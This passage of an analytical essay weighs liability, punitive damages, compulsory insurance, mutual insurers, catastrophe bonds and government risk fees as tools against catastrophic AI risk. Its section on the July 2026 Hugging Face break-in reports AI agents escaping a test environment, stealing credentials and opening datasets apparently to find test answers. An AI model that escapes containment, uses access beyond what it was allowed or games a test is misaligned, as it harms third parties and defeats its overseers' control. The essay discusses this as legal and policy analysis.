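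Weil defines Cₜ as expected harm, but then says that it should be easy to estimate because it is essentially the harm the system has actually done. The two figures would be close for a system that causes thousands of small injuries, but they differ by a factor of ten for a single incident that had a 10% chance of happening. If the jury used the $1 billion of actual harm, the award would be $8.7 billion instead of $87 billion. The precaution halves N, so it would now halve the award as well as the chance of having to pay it. Even so, it would save the developer only about $1.35 billion, counting the catastrophe too, and the developer would decline it. A statute or jury instruction would need to specify that Cₜ means the harm expected in advance.

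Developers can also avoid finding out about a danger. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that when a company tests its products, plaintiffs can use the results to show that it knew of a risk, which may expose it to punitive damages. He expects this problem to be worse in AI than in industries where a regulator requires testing. Weil's scheme would add to it by making a documented estimate of catastrophe extremely expensive. Weil's standard also covers what a developer should have known, but plaintiffs would find it hard to prove what a test would have found if the developer never ran it.

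Publishing a model's weights can hide a developer's connection to the harm. Ramakrishnan explains that when a developer runs the model on its own servers, its records may show who used it in an attack. If the attacker ran a downloaded copy, victims may never be able to prove which model was used. A developer that feared a very large award would therefore have a reason to publish the weights, even if that was more dangerous.

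### What a jury would have to estimate

Weil suggests estimating N from tests of the system. For each way it could cause a catastrophe, one set of tests would estimate the probability that it is capable of doing so, and another the probability that it would do so if it were capable. Suppose these are 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The expected harm is then $10 million, but it would be $1 billion if the other side's expert put the second probability at 1 in 10. Adding up the results for every known way the system could cause a catastrophe gives a minimum for N, since nobody can test for those that nobody has thought of.

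Juries already put figures on things that are hard to measure, such as pain and suffering, after hearing experts who disagree. Weil argues that jury estimates need not be accurate as long as they are not consistently too high or too low, because developers respond to the average award they expect.

That argument assumes that the developer can pay the highest awards. Suppose the right award is $87 billion, and a jury is equally likely to award $20 billion or $154 billion. The average award is correct, but the developer has only $129 billion left after paying compensation, so it pays about $75 billion on average. Even unbiased errors therefore weaken deterrence.

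Hindsight may also bias juries. Reid Hastie and W. Kip Viscusi argued that juries set punitive damages badly because an accident looks more likely after it has happened than it did beforehand. Lempert's *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* disputes their case for changing the law. Hindsight could mislead jurors in either direction here, because they would know that the small accident happened and the large one did not.

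Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, doubts that developers would learn much from such unpredictable awards about which risks to reduce, and suspects that some would rather spend the money on lawyers. He proposes that the government charge developers a fee in advance, based on experts' estimates of the risk. Critics object that risk estimates are uncertain, and Weil replies that regulation requires even more knowledge, because a regulator must know both how large a danger is and what to do about it.

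Another technical problem is that courts value a death mainly by what the family loses. Applied literally, that rule would set the damages for a quick and painless extinction at zero, since no relatives would survive. Weil doubts that a court persuaded by the rest of his argument would apply the rule this way, but a legislature could settle the question by letting courts count the value of the life itself.

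### The malice requirement

American courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. A developer that was merely careless, or that was strictly liable despite being careful, would owe only compensation. Weil's scheme would have to cover both, because even a careful developer can create a large uninsurable risk.

Some legal scholars objected to the requirement before anyone applied it to AI. Calandrillo (2012) argues that punitive damages should make up for times when a defendant escapes liability, even if its behaviour was not outrageous. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell made a similar economic argument. Courts have not adopted it, and Weil does not expect them to adopt his version either. Many people think punitive damages should express disapproval, and it seems unfair to punish a firm that did nothing wrong.

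The malice requirement might exclude fewer of the worst cases than Weil fears. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer would invite punitive damages if it admitted releasing a dangerous model whose risks it did not know how to reduce. The developer in the example might be in this position if it had released the system after its own tests indicated a 1% chance of a trillion-dollar accident. But a developer that had run no such tests would be harder to punish, so the requirement also gives developers a reason to avoid learning about the risk.

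### The constitutional limit

The US Supreme Court limits punitive damages under the Due Process Clause. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), BMW had sold an Alabama man a repainted car as new. A jury put his loss at $4,000 and awarded $4 million in punitive damages, which the state's highest court cut to $2 million. The Supreme Court found the reduced award, 500 times the loss, grossly excessive. It told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compared with the harm or potential harm, and what civil penalties the law set for similar conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it rejected punitive damages of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would be constitutional.

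Calandrillo describes the result as a presumptive limit of ten times actual damages, and calls the limit arbitrary. The $87 billion award in the example is 87 times the compensation. At ten times, the developer would owe $10 billion in punitive damages. The precaution would then save the developer at most $1.2 billion, so the developer would not take it.

Weil's supporters could point to the words "potential harm". In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993) the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on a loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victims millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the lawsuit, although the danger to them can show how reprehensible the conduct was. Nearly all the harm in N would fall on such people.

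### What a statute could change

A state legislature could abolish the malice requirement for AI, because statutes override the rules that state judges have developed. It could also announce the new damages before the first accident. A court can only announce them when it decides a case, which might be too late if AI develops quickly.

No state or federal statute can repeal the constitutional limit on punitive damages, but one could make a large award easier to defend. The limit exists partly to give defendants fair notice of the penalties they face, and a formula published in the statute would give that notice. Weil therefore thinks the Constitution might not bar awards under such a law. This seems too optimistic, because notice does not remove the objection to punishing a firm for harm to people outside the lawsuit.

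A legislature might do better to call the extra sum a civil penalty and collect it for the state. Courts generally give legislatures more freedom over the size of statutory penalties than they give juries over punitive damages. But the Constitution also forbids excessive fines, and it is unclear how courts would apply that rule to a harm that never happened. Weil suggests paying part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund, and Hanson would send much of the money to a wider group than the victims.

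Passing any such law would be difficult. Weil told AXRP that legislatures almost never make it easier to sue, and that many of the state legislators he has spoken to are afraid of the technology lobby. He thinks his proposal would look more moderate if politicians were seriously considering a ban.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, proposes much less in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), its summary of a model law. Frontier developers would be strictly liable, but only after a catastrophe such as 100 deaths or $1 billion of property damage. The summary includes civil penalties but no punitive damages for uninsurable risks. Under this law, victims of the $1 billion warning incident could recover their losses if the harm was to property, but the developer would pay them nothing extra for having risked a trillion-dollar accident.

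### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They stole credentials and opened five datasets, apparently to find the test's answers. Hugging Face reported no effect on the other models and datasets it hosts.

Two plaintiffs have sued OpenAI over the hack of Hugging Face. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued on September 29, alleging that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that LASST wants a court order against further break-ins and says the hack forced it to divert resources to educating regulators and the public. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". California's attorney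 general sued on November 16 for public nuisance and unfair competition, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The state wants an injunction and $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation.

Weil's scheme relies on punitive damages, which depend on a plaintiff having a compensable loss. Hugging Face has the clearest claim to compensation, for what it spent investigating and repairing the damage, but does not appear to have sued. LASST would first have to convince a court that its diverted resources were a loss for which OpenAI should pay.

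A court would then have to decide whether OpenAI was responsible for what its agents did. A California law in force since January prevents a defendant from arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). But the computer crime law applies to someone who "knowingly" gains access without permission, so LASST may still have to show what people at OpenAI knew. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), an article on insurance by the British law firm Stewarts, argues that a company should not be treated as intending what its AI agent did, because intent is a human state of mind. Under strict liability, a court could award compensation without deciding what the company knew or intended.

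Under current law, a plaintiff seeking punitive damages in California would generally have to prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, and trace the fault to someone senior in the company. OpenAI ran the July test mainly with an internal research model that had reduced safeguards. That might have been a reasonable way to measure what the model could do if OpenAI believed the test environment was secure. The state also alleges that another agent escaped on September 20, after OpenAI had tightened security, and that the training run continued for two hours after OpenAI detected the escape. If that is true, recklessness would be easier to prove for September than for July, because by then OpenAI knew that its agents could escape.

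Under Weil's scheme, the court would not need to find malice, but it would have to estimate how likely it was, before the test, that the agents would cause an uninsurable catastrophe. Suppose Hugging Face proved $10 million in costs, and harm of about that size was almost certain to result from such testing. The punitive damages would then roughly equal the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the harm it would cause. If the chance of a trillion-dollar accident was one in a million, Hugging Face would receive an extra $1 million. If it was one in a thousand, the extra award would be $1 billion, ten times the presumptive constitutional limit.

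The elasticity would probably be high, because better isolation and monitoring would also make it harder for an agent to escape and do something worse. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". In its complaint, the state says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If so, this kind of failure gives plenty of warning, as Weil's scheme requires, though many of those incidents may not have harmed anyone who could sue. The state also says that OpenAI had publicly reported only 27 of them, and the prospect of a billion-dollar award would give a developer more reason to keep such incidents private.

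## Compulsory insurance and a mutual insurer for frontier developers

Punitive damages stop adding deterrence once an award exceeds what the developer owns. Compulsory insurance would raise that limit, because a developer could not release a dangerous system until an insurer had agreed to pay part of any judgment. The insurer would charge a premium in advance, so the developer would pay some of the cost of a possible catastrophe while it could still act to prevent one.

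### Why developers don't buy enough cover

A developer that could not pay for a catastrophe has little reason to insure against one, because most of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows that even a small policy leaves such a party worse off, because an accident would still take all its remaining assets.

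George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said the largest AI companies were willing to buy billions of dollars of insurance but that nobody sells it on that scale, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. This is consistent with Shavell's result, because a developer with $130 billion that insures against a $5 billion lawsuit is protecting money it would otherwise have to pay. A policy can also reassure investors and regulators.

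A mandate would make the developer insure harm above $130 billion as well. It would also replace a possible future loss with a premium due now. If the insurer charged careful developers less, a developer that took a precaution would save on its premium this year, even if no accident ever happened. That could matter to managers who focus more on this year's costs than on a disaster that may never happen.

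### How much cover the precaution requires

In the invented example, a $2 billion precaution halves a 1% chance of a trillion-dollar accident. The developer buys it only if it has at least $400 billion at stake. It has $130 billion of its own, so the law would have to require another $270 billion of cover. A fair premium would be $2.7 billion without the precaution and $1.35 billion with it. The precaution would then save the developer $1.35 billion in premiums and $0.65 billion in expected losses of its own money, which together equal the precaution's $2 billion cost.

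This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has taken the precaution. Otherwise it has to charge $2.7 billion either way, and the insurance gives the developer no extra reason to take care. It even slightly weakens the developer's existing incentive, because paying the premium leaves the developer with less to lose. Shavell calls this effect a premium-related moral hazard, and it is tiny for a rare accident.

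| Cover required on top of the developer's $130 billion | Fair premium without the precaution | Value of the precaution if it halves the premium | Value of the precaution if the premium is flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $0.65 billion | $0.65 billion |
| $2 billion | $0.02 billion | $0.66 billion | $0.65 billion |
| $20 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.75 billion | $0.65 billion |
| $270 billion | $2.7 billion | $2 billion | $0.64 billion |
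| $870 billion | $8.7 billion | $5 billion | $0.61 billion |

In the table, the developer still loses its own money after the accident. If the law also capped the developer's liability at the amount of its cover, the insurer would pay the whole judgment. A flat premium would then leave the developer with no financial reason to take the precaution.

Even a flat premium can discourage a release that isn't worth the risk. With $270 billion of cover, releasing the system costs the developer $4 billion, including the premium and its own expected loss of $1.3 billion, so it would no longer release a system that earned it only $3 billion.

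### Minimum assets or insurance?

A government could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets before they release anything. Shavell finds that such a rule helps by keeping out the parties who would take the least care. But it also keeps out some parties whose activity is worth more than the harm it does, even though they take too little care. In his model, the best asset requirement is therefore always lower than the possible harm.

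A $400 billion asset requirement would exclude the developer in the example. If its system would bring society $20 billion of benefits and, without the precaution, $10 billion of expected harm to other people, keeping it off the market would lose society a net $10 billion. The rule would also limit the market to a few very rich companies.

Compulsory insurance can be more selective than a minimum-asset rule. In one of Shavell's examples, an activity has a 10% chance of causing harm of 100, regardless of precautions. Two-thirds of people would gain 5 from it and the rest would gain 15. The expected harm is 10, so only those who gain 15 should take part. To exclude everyone who gains 5 and would otherwise take part, an asset rule must require at least 50, which also excludes people who would gain 15 but own less than 50. If everyone must instead be able to pay the full 100, with insurance covering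 any shortfall, taking part costs each person 10. Those who gain 5 drop out, and those who gain 15 can stay if they have 10 to pay for the cover.

If insurers can observe care and set premiums accordingly, the best insurance requirement always does better than the best asset rule. If they can't, either may be better, because compulsory insurance leads people to take less care. In another of Shavell's examples, a precaution that costs 2.49 would save an uninsured person with assets of 50 an expected 2.50. After paying for compulsory cover, he has only about 46 left to lose, so the precaution would save him 2.32 and he stops taking it.

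These results concern individuals who may be unable to afford a premium. Firms can often borrow against future profits, so a premium is less likely to stop a firm from operating when its product is worth the risk. Shavell concludes that in that case full cover is desirable for firms that might harm outsiders, again provided that insurers can observe care.

The result changes if injurers control how bad an accident is instead of how likely it is. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, find that it can then be best to ban judgment-proof parties from the activity altogether. AI developers can probably affect both likelihood and severity. They can make an escape less likely and limit what an escaped system can do.

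### When insurance makes an industry safer

Trout sets out a framework for judging whether insurance would reduce harm in a particular industry, despite moral hazard. The first step is to identify what makes firms careless, because insurers can improve only on behaviour that is already too risky. The second is to judge how likely insurers are to correct the problem, given the kind of firm, risk and insurer involved and how much insurers compete.

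The risk that developers are judgment-proof is a small part of Trout's case for insuring them. He asked whether each could pay a liability of $20 billion, which he takes to be about the most cover any company can buy. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could. He thought several start-ups could not, and was unsure about Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic now has more than ten times that amount in cash. Trout accepts that insurers would do little about the largest developers' inability to pay for the worst accidents.

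He puts more weight on other problems. Developers are competing for market share, and their founders may be overconfident. Safety research is expensive and rivals can copy the results, so each developer does too little of it. One developer's disaster could also damage the whole industry's reputation. An insurer has money at stake but doesn't compete with the developers, and if it covers all of them, it benefits from research that makes any of them safer.

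Trout expects insurance to help most with rare catastrophes that hurt bystanders, who, unlike injured customers, can't put pressure on the firm by no longer buying its product. One example he gave in 2025 is an AI model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits serious cybercrimes. OpenAI's agents did something close to this at Hugging Face the following July.

The evidence from pollution gives this some support. Studies that Trout cites found that insurance sometimes made firms more careless about small, frequent releases but reduced catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks. However, inspectors know how storage tanks corrode and what a sound one looks like, whereas an AI insurer would have much less knowledge of this kind.

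### A broad mandate and a narrow one

Trout describes two possible insurance mandates and thinks one of them would achieve very little. That mandate would apply to many developers and to businesses that use their models, and would cover a wide range of harms up to about $100 million. Insurers could write exclusions into the policies. He expects several insurers to compete by charging too little, then wait for claims to show how large the risk was. They would almost certainly exclude catastrophes if the law let them, as they already exclude much ordinary AI harm.

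The largest companies could avoid even this by using a "pure captive", an insurance company that insures only its parent. Many corporations own one. A developer that met the mandate through its captive would be insuring itself, so victims would have no new money to claim and nobody outside the company would have examined the risk.

Trout prefers a mandate that would require only the few developers at the frontier to insure, and only against named catastrophes. Each would need at least about $2 billion of cover. Policies could not exclude attacks on critical infrastructure or harm from biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Cover from captive insurers would not meet the requirement, and any insurer would need a strong financial strength rating.

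Insurers would probably not offer that much by themselves. Trout estimates from conversations with them that a few might cover up to a few hundred million dollars, at a price of 6% to 10% of the sum insured. He expects the market to fail above about $500 million. The government could then encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, or threaten to make insurance companies cover the risk together through a joint underwriting association. Trout would use the threat to make the mutual more attractive.

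A $2 billion policy would barely affect the decision in the example. Even at 10% of the sum insured, the premium would be $200 million a year. If the precaution halved that premium, it would be worth $0.75 billion to the developer, who would still refuse to spend $2 billion on it. The insurer would have no reason to insist on the precaution, because it has far less at stake in a trillion-dollar accident than the developer does, and its expected loss would fall by only $10 million.

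The narrow mandate therefore has to work through inspections, conditions and research, and the developer could already pay the whole $2 billion. An insurer might still spend a few million dollars finding cheap precautions that an overconfident developer had missed. Those precautions could be very valuable, but this is a much weaker argument for insurance than the claim that it would make developers weigh the full cost of a catastrophe.

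### The case for a mutual

Trout expects a mutual to charge lower premiums than a commercial insurer, because it returns any surplus to the firms it insures instead of paying shareholders. A mutual's members also know more about one another's work than an outside insurer could, and each has a reason to object when another takes a risk that might cost them all money. Developers could lend the mutual their engineers, as nuclear operators have done in similar programmes.

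The mutual would probably be the only insurer in its market, which Trout counts as an advantage. An insurer with competitors may pay to make a customer safer and then lose that customer to a rival that offers a lower premium. A single insurer would keep the benefit. The mandate would also stop a developer from dropping its insurance once it has become safer.

But a single insurer might also hold safety back. Under negligence, courts often judge a developer by what others in the industry do, so a mutual that funded better precautions could make all its members easier to sue. Trout suggests the mutual would help the worst developers reach the industry's standard but might resist raising it. He prefers strict liability partly because developers would pay for the harm whatever the standard, so the mutual would have less reason to keep the standard low.

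Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist (2026) discuss a mutual insurer in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*. It would set standards for its members, have them review one another's incidents and pool their safety research. They object that courts are slow and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers instead of expert investigations of what went wrong.

Trout and Kvist both work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which Kvist co-founded, according to Hindustan Times. A law requiring AI insurance could bring AIUC a lot of business. According to a disclosure in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026), Trout finished the research behind his framework before he joined, and AIUC did not pay for it.

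Peer review is probably the most useful part of the proposal. California alleges that OpenAI publicly reported only about a third of the times it lost control of its agents during testing. A mutual could require its members to report such incidents to engineers who would understand them, without publishing every detail. But developers have strong reasons to resist. They compete for the same customers and would be showing their mistakes, and perhaps their methods, to their closest rivals. American electric utilities had less to fear when they began inspecting one another's reactors, because they mostly served separate regions.

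A mutual also needs a way to enforce its rules. If insurance is optional, a developer that dislikes the rules can leave. If the law requires insurance before release and no other insurer sells it, a developer expelled from the mutual could not release new systems. Expulsion would then be a strong sanction, but it would let a group of companies decide whether a competitor could stay in business, so a regulator would have to supervise the mutual and hear appeals.

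In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist describe earlier successes, starting with the fire insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick. Insurers later paid for a laboratory that tested electrical products, and in 1959 they set up a road safety institute that rated cars and lobbied for airbags. These are good examples of insurers doing useful research. But houses burned and cars crashed every year, so insurers could see which precautions worked. A mutual that insures only AI catastrophes might go for decades without a claim, so it would have to learn from tests and near misses.

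### The record of cyber insurance

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff use the history of cyber insurance to argue against relying on insurers. Insurers have sold cyber policies for decades, but most policies still have low limits or exclude the largest attacks. As Trout summarises their argument, insurers would find it very hard to work out how much riskier one AI developer is than another, so they would probably base premiums on things that are easy to check, such as a developer's size and the industries that use its products.

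In the example, such a premium would be nearly flat. A developer would pay more if it had more customers, but would get no discount for taking the $2 billion precaution.

Trout agrees that pricing the risk would be hard, but argues that a government agency would face the same difficulty because most of the experts work for AI companies, and that a mutual could at least borrow them. He adds that premiums based on size would discourage developers from releasing too many systems too quickly, even if they did not reward care. The example supports him, since the flat $2.7 billion premium stops the release of the system that earns $3 billion. But that premium is for $270 billion of cover. With $2 billion of cover priced at 10%, the release would still go ahead.

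Insurers can also refuse to cover a developer that doesn't take specific precautions. Many cyber insurers require customers to use a second proof of identity when they log in, and Trout suggests that an AI insurer could require protection against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI system reads. Such requirements could work well for known weaknesses with known remedies. They would help less against a system that hides its intentions from its developer, because nobody could be sure which precaution to require.

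Kenneth Abraham and Schwarcz made a more general case against insurers as regulators in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). According to Trout, they and other critics describe insurers that failed to control moral hazard, underpriced their policies to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information that might be used against them in court. Abraham and Schwarcz also point out that competing insurers gain little from making their customers safer, the problem Trout hopes a single insurer would solve.

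The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. According to Trout, even the sceptics accept that specialised insurers can reduce losses, and his narrow mandate is an attempt to create such an insurer. The critics' evidence is still a good reason to doubt an ordinary mandate that lets general insurers compete for the business. Neither side has an example of a specialised insurer that learned to price one firm's risk of an unprecedented catastrophe.

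Some AI insurers already test the systems they cover, often by simulating how frequently a model makes mistakes, which Hindustan Times describes as a "de facto audit". But the harms they can learn from are mostly ordinary. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that misinformation dominated AI incidents and that lawsuits were concentrated on intellectual property. An insurer could become very good at pricing copyright claims without learning much about the chance that a model will help someone release a virus.

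Trout also considers whether an AI insurance industry would lobby against stricter liability, and whether private inspections would give governments an excuse not to develop their own expertise. On lobbying, he cites a study that found insurers had surprisingly little influence on the American tort reforms of the 1970s and 1980s. He accepts that the worry about expertise is justified, but replies that insurers sometimes help regulators, as when they campaigned for airbags. A mutual run by the companies it inspects would give a government more reason to keep its own inspectors.

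### Cover that rises with dangerous capabilities

Weil would also require developers to carry insurance, alongside strict liability and punitive damages. The required cover would rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), a summary of a talk he gave in February.

Basing the required cover on the harm a model could do, regardless of the developer's size, would reduce the problem that Shavell found with minimum requirements. A start-up whose model could do only limited damage would need little cover and could stay in business, while a developer whose model could help design a weapon would need far more.

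Someone would have to measure those capabilities before release, and the developer would prefer a low result. If the developer ran the tests itself, it could choose tests that were easy to pass or stop once it had an acceptable result, so a regulator or insurer would need to test the model independently. Two equally capable models would need the same amount of cover however carefully each was guarded, so the premium per dollar insured should be lower for the better-guarded one. Without that discount, Weil's requirement would discourage dangerous capabilities but would not reward the $2 billion precaution.

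Insurance would also make Weil's punitive damages work in more cases. In the example, the developer can pay the full punitive award only if a billion-dollar warning incident is at least about 6.7% likely. With $270 billion of cover, the harm that nobody could pay for falls from $870 billion to $600 billion, which reduces the award. The developer could then pay the award from its own money if a warning incident was at least a little under 5% likely. If the policy also paid punitive damages, a warning incident would need to be only about 1.5% likely. But the insurer would then be paying the developer's punishment, so the premium would have to depend on how careful the developer is.

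### Cash deposits and surety bonds

A government could require developers to set money aside without involving an insurer. For example, a developer would pay a cash deposit before releasing a system and get it back later if no accident happened. After an accident, the state would use the deposit to pay victims, so the developer would bear the loss.

A deposit out of money that the developer already has doesn't increase what it can lose, but it stops the developer from spending that money before an accident. If the developer deposits $100 billion of its $130 billion, a trillion-dollar accident still takes all $130 billion, and the precaution is still worth $0.65 billion. Suppose that without the deposit, it would have spent $80 billion on rented computers before the accident. It would have had only $50 billion left to lose, and the precaution would have been worth $0.25 billion. The deposit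 keeps at least $100 billion at stake, so the precaution is worth at least $0.5 billion. The deposit also keeps suppliers and lenders from competing with the victims for that money.

The state could strengthen the incentive by requiring a smaller deposit from careful developers. Suppose a developer loses 4% a year on the money it deposits. Returning $50 billion to a developer that took the precaution would save it $2 billion a year, enough to pay for the precaution. The state, like an insurer, would have to check that the developer had taken it.

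A surety bond smaller than the developer's assets adds almost no incentive to take care, because the developer must repay the surety. A larger bond puts the surety's own money at risk. Suppose a surety backs the developer for $400 billion and holds everything the developer owns as collateral. After the accident, the surety pays $400 billion, recovers $130 billion and loses $270 billion.

The surety is then in the same position as an insurer that sold $270 billion of cover. If it could tell whether the developer had taken the precaution, it would charge about $2.7 billion without it and half as much with it, a saving just large enough to make the developer willing to take it. Such a surety would be hard to find. By Trout's figures, American property and casualty insurers have about $1.1 trillion of spare capital to support all their policies, and this one bond would put about a quarter of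 it at risk.

### Catastrophe bonds

Catastrophe bonds could bring in money from investors outside the insurance industry. The investors put their money into a trust up front, and the trust pays them interest. If a specified disaster happens, they lose some or all of their money, which goes towards the claims. Otherwise, they get their money back when the bond ends. Insurers often use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, turned to them for earthquake insurance, according to a 2020 news report that Trout cites.

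AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for the extreme AI risks that ordinary insurance can't handle, and argues that they would compel developers to adopt tougher safety standards. One clear advantage for victims is that the money is set aside before a disaster, whereas a mutual might have to collect it from developers whose income had just collapsed.

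The bonds' effect on the developer is less certain. The investors bear the loss, so the developer becomes more careful only if care lowers the interest it pays. After selling a three-year bond at a fixed rate, it could cut its safety spending without paying more interest until it needed to sell another bond. Investors who each own a small part of a bond are also less likely than an insurer to send engineers to inspect the developer. Shorter bonds would help, as would an independent inspector whose reports changed the interest rate.

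Catastrophe bonds could also be very expensive. Suppose investors want 5% a year for taking the risk, on top of the 1% they expect to lose. A $270 billion bond would cost the developer $16.2 billion a year, six times the fair insurance premium. Investors accept less for hurricane risk partly because hurricanes rarely affect the stock market, but an AI catastrophe could destroy much of the value of the world's largest companies on the same day the bondholders lost their money.

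Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* objects that insurance, bonds and capital requirements all assume that someone can pay for the harm afterwards. This overlooks how premiums and inspections can help prevent accidents that people would survive, but the objection is correct for human extinction. An insurer would never pay a claim for extinction, so neither a competitive premium nor the interest on a catastrophe bond would include anything for that risk.

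Trout expects efforts to prevent smaller catastrophes to also reduce the risk of extinction, to the extent that the two risks are correlated. Isolating AI agents better during testing could plausibly reduce both. But no insurer would give a developer a discount for a precaution that prevented only extinction.

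## Government risk fees and liability shared among rivals

A government, unlike a private insurer, could charge developers for the risk of human extinction, because it can base the charge on the harm rather than the claims it expects to pay. In 2024 Trout proposed that the state act as insurer of last resort for AI and charge developers according to the danger they create. If a developer went bankrupt, Friedman would instead make its rivals pay what it could not. Both proposals require someone to estimate how dangerous each developer is.

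### How Trout would set the fee

Trout's programme would be compulsory for any developer that trains a model with more than a certain amount of "effective compute", the number of calculations in the training run adjusted for how efficient the algorithms are. The developer would pay a fee for each such run, and in return the government would cover claims for disasters that private insurers can't cover.

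An agency such as the Department of Homeland Security would estimate the cost of several possible disasters. It would then ask a large group of experts, perhaps once a year, how likely each disaster was for a model trained with a given amount of compute. The group would include independent researchers, insurers, government specialists and the developers. The agency would multiply each disaster's probability by its cost, add up the results to get the expected harm, and base its fees on that total. The scale of fees would stay fixed until the next survey, and only developers that had answered the most recent survey could train a new frontier model.

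Trout wants to improve on the fees that the US government once charged nuclear operators for a similar promise. The government set each fee by multiplying the plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so an operator could lower its fee only by designing a smaller plant, not by running it more carefully.

Trout's own fee could have the same fault. He recommends making it a function of effective compute, which is the only fact about the model in his sample survey question. A developer that took an expensive precaution would then pay as much as one that didn't. Trout also refers to "individualized" fees, so the agency could ask outside experts about each developer separately, but they would need to know what precautions that developer takes. AI Frontiers proposes using an independent index of developers' safety practices to set the interest on catastrophe bonds, and an agency could use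 a similar index to adjust its fees.

### Paying experts for honest estimates

Paying forecasters according to whether their predictions come true can work for rain but not for human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or collect. It works badly even for disasters that people would survive, since a year without one is almost as likely when the annual chance is 1% as when it is 0.1%.

Trout would therefore use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert estimates the risk and also predicts how many of the others will choose each possible estimate. The agency then pays more for estimates that prove more common than the group predicted. The main part of the score is

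ln(actual share of experts giving the answer / predicted share)

In this invented survey, the experts who chose 1% would earn the most.

| Estimated chance of disaster | Predicted share of experts | Actual share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 50% | 35% | −0.36 |
| About 1% | 25% | 40% | 0.47 |
| Above 10% | 25% | 25% | 0 |

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. An expert who believes the chance is 1% probably expects others to have seen similar evidence, so she expects more people to give that answer than the rest of the group expects. She therefore gets the best expected score by answering honestly, as long as she thinks most of the others will too.

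Developers have a reason to understate the risk, because a low estimate reduces their fees. Suppose the fee is $8.7 billion and depends on the average of 100 estimates. A developer that answered zero instead of 1% would save $87 million, so it would have to be paid more than that for an honest answer. Trout suggests making the payments very large, or ignoring a developer's estimate when calculating its own fee. The second option removes the motive to understate the risk, but it leaves out the estimates of the people who know most about the system. It also gives developers a reason to exaggerate, since a high estimate raises their competitors' fees. Trout would make independent experts the majority of those surveyed, fine developers for colluding and reward whistleblowers.

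The greater weakness is that the method rewards honesty without checking whether the answers are correct. If most experts make the same mistake, the agency will pay them for it. Trout also says that experts must predict one another's answers from their own information, not from a recent survey, and would bar participants from running such a survey shortly before the government's. But AI researchers' opinions are already public. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 experts in which the median respondent put the chance of an extinction-level event at 5%, and a tenth of respondents put it at 25% or more. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

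### The fee in the invented example

In the invented example, a trillion-dollar accident has a 1% chance of happening and the developer could not pay for $870 billion of the harm, so the fee would be $8.7 billion. The $2 billion precaution would halve the chance of the accident, which would cut the fee by $4.35 billion and the developer's expected losses of its own money by $0.65 billion. The developer would buy the precaution because it would save $5 billion in total, the same amount that the precaution saves society.

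The fee also corrects the developer's decision about whether to release the system. With the precaution, releasing it would cost the developer $7 billion, the same as the full cost to society, so the developer would drop a system that earned only $3 billion.

The next table shows what happens if the experts misjudge the risk by a factor of ten, assuming that the developer knows the true risk and that the experts are right that the precaution halves it.

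| Experts' estimate without the precaution | Fee without it | Fee with it | Value of the precaution to the developer | Earnings needed to justify release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (too low) | $0.87 billion | $0.44 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 1% (correct) | $8.7 billion | $4.35 billion | $5 billion | $7 billion |
| 10% (too high) | $87 billion | $43.5 billion | $44 billion | $46 billion |

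If the estimate is far too low, the developer declines the precaution and releases the system that earns $3 billion. If it is far too high, the developer would spend up to $44 billion on a precaution that saves society only $5 billion. It would also abandon a system that earned $20 billion, even though the system's full cost to society is only $7 billion. Smaller errors do less damage. For example, the developer still buys the precaution if the experts put the chance at about 0.31%, less than a third of the true figure.

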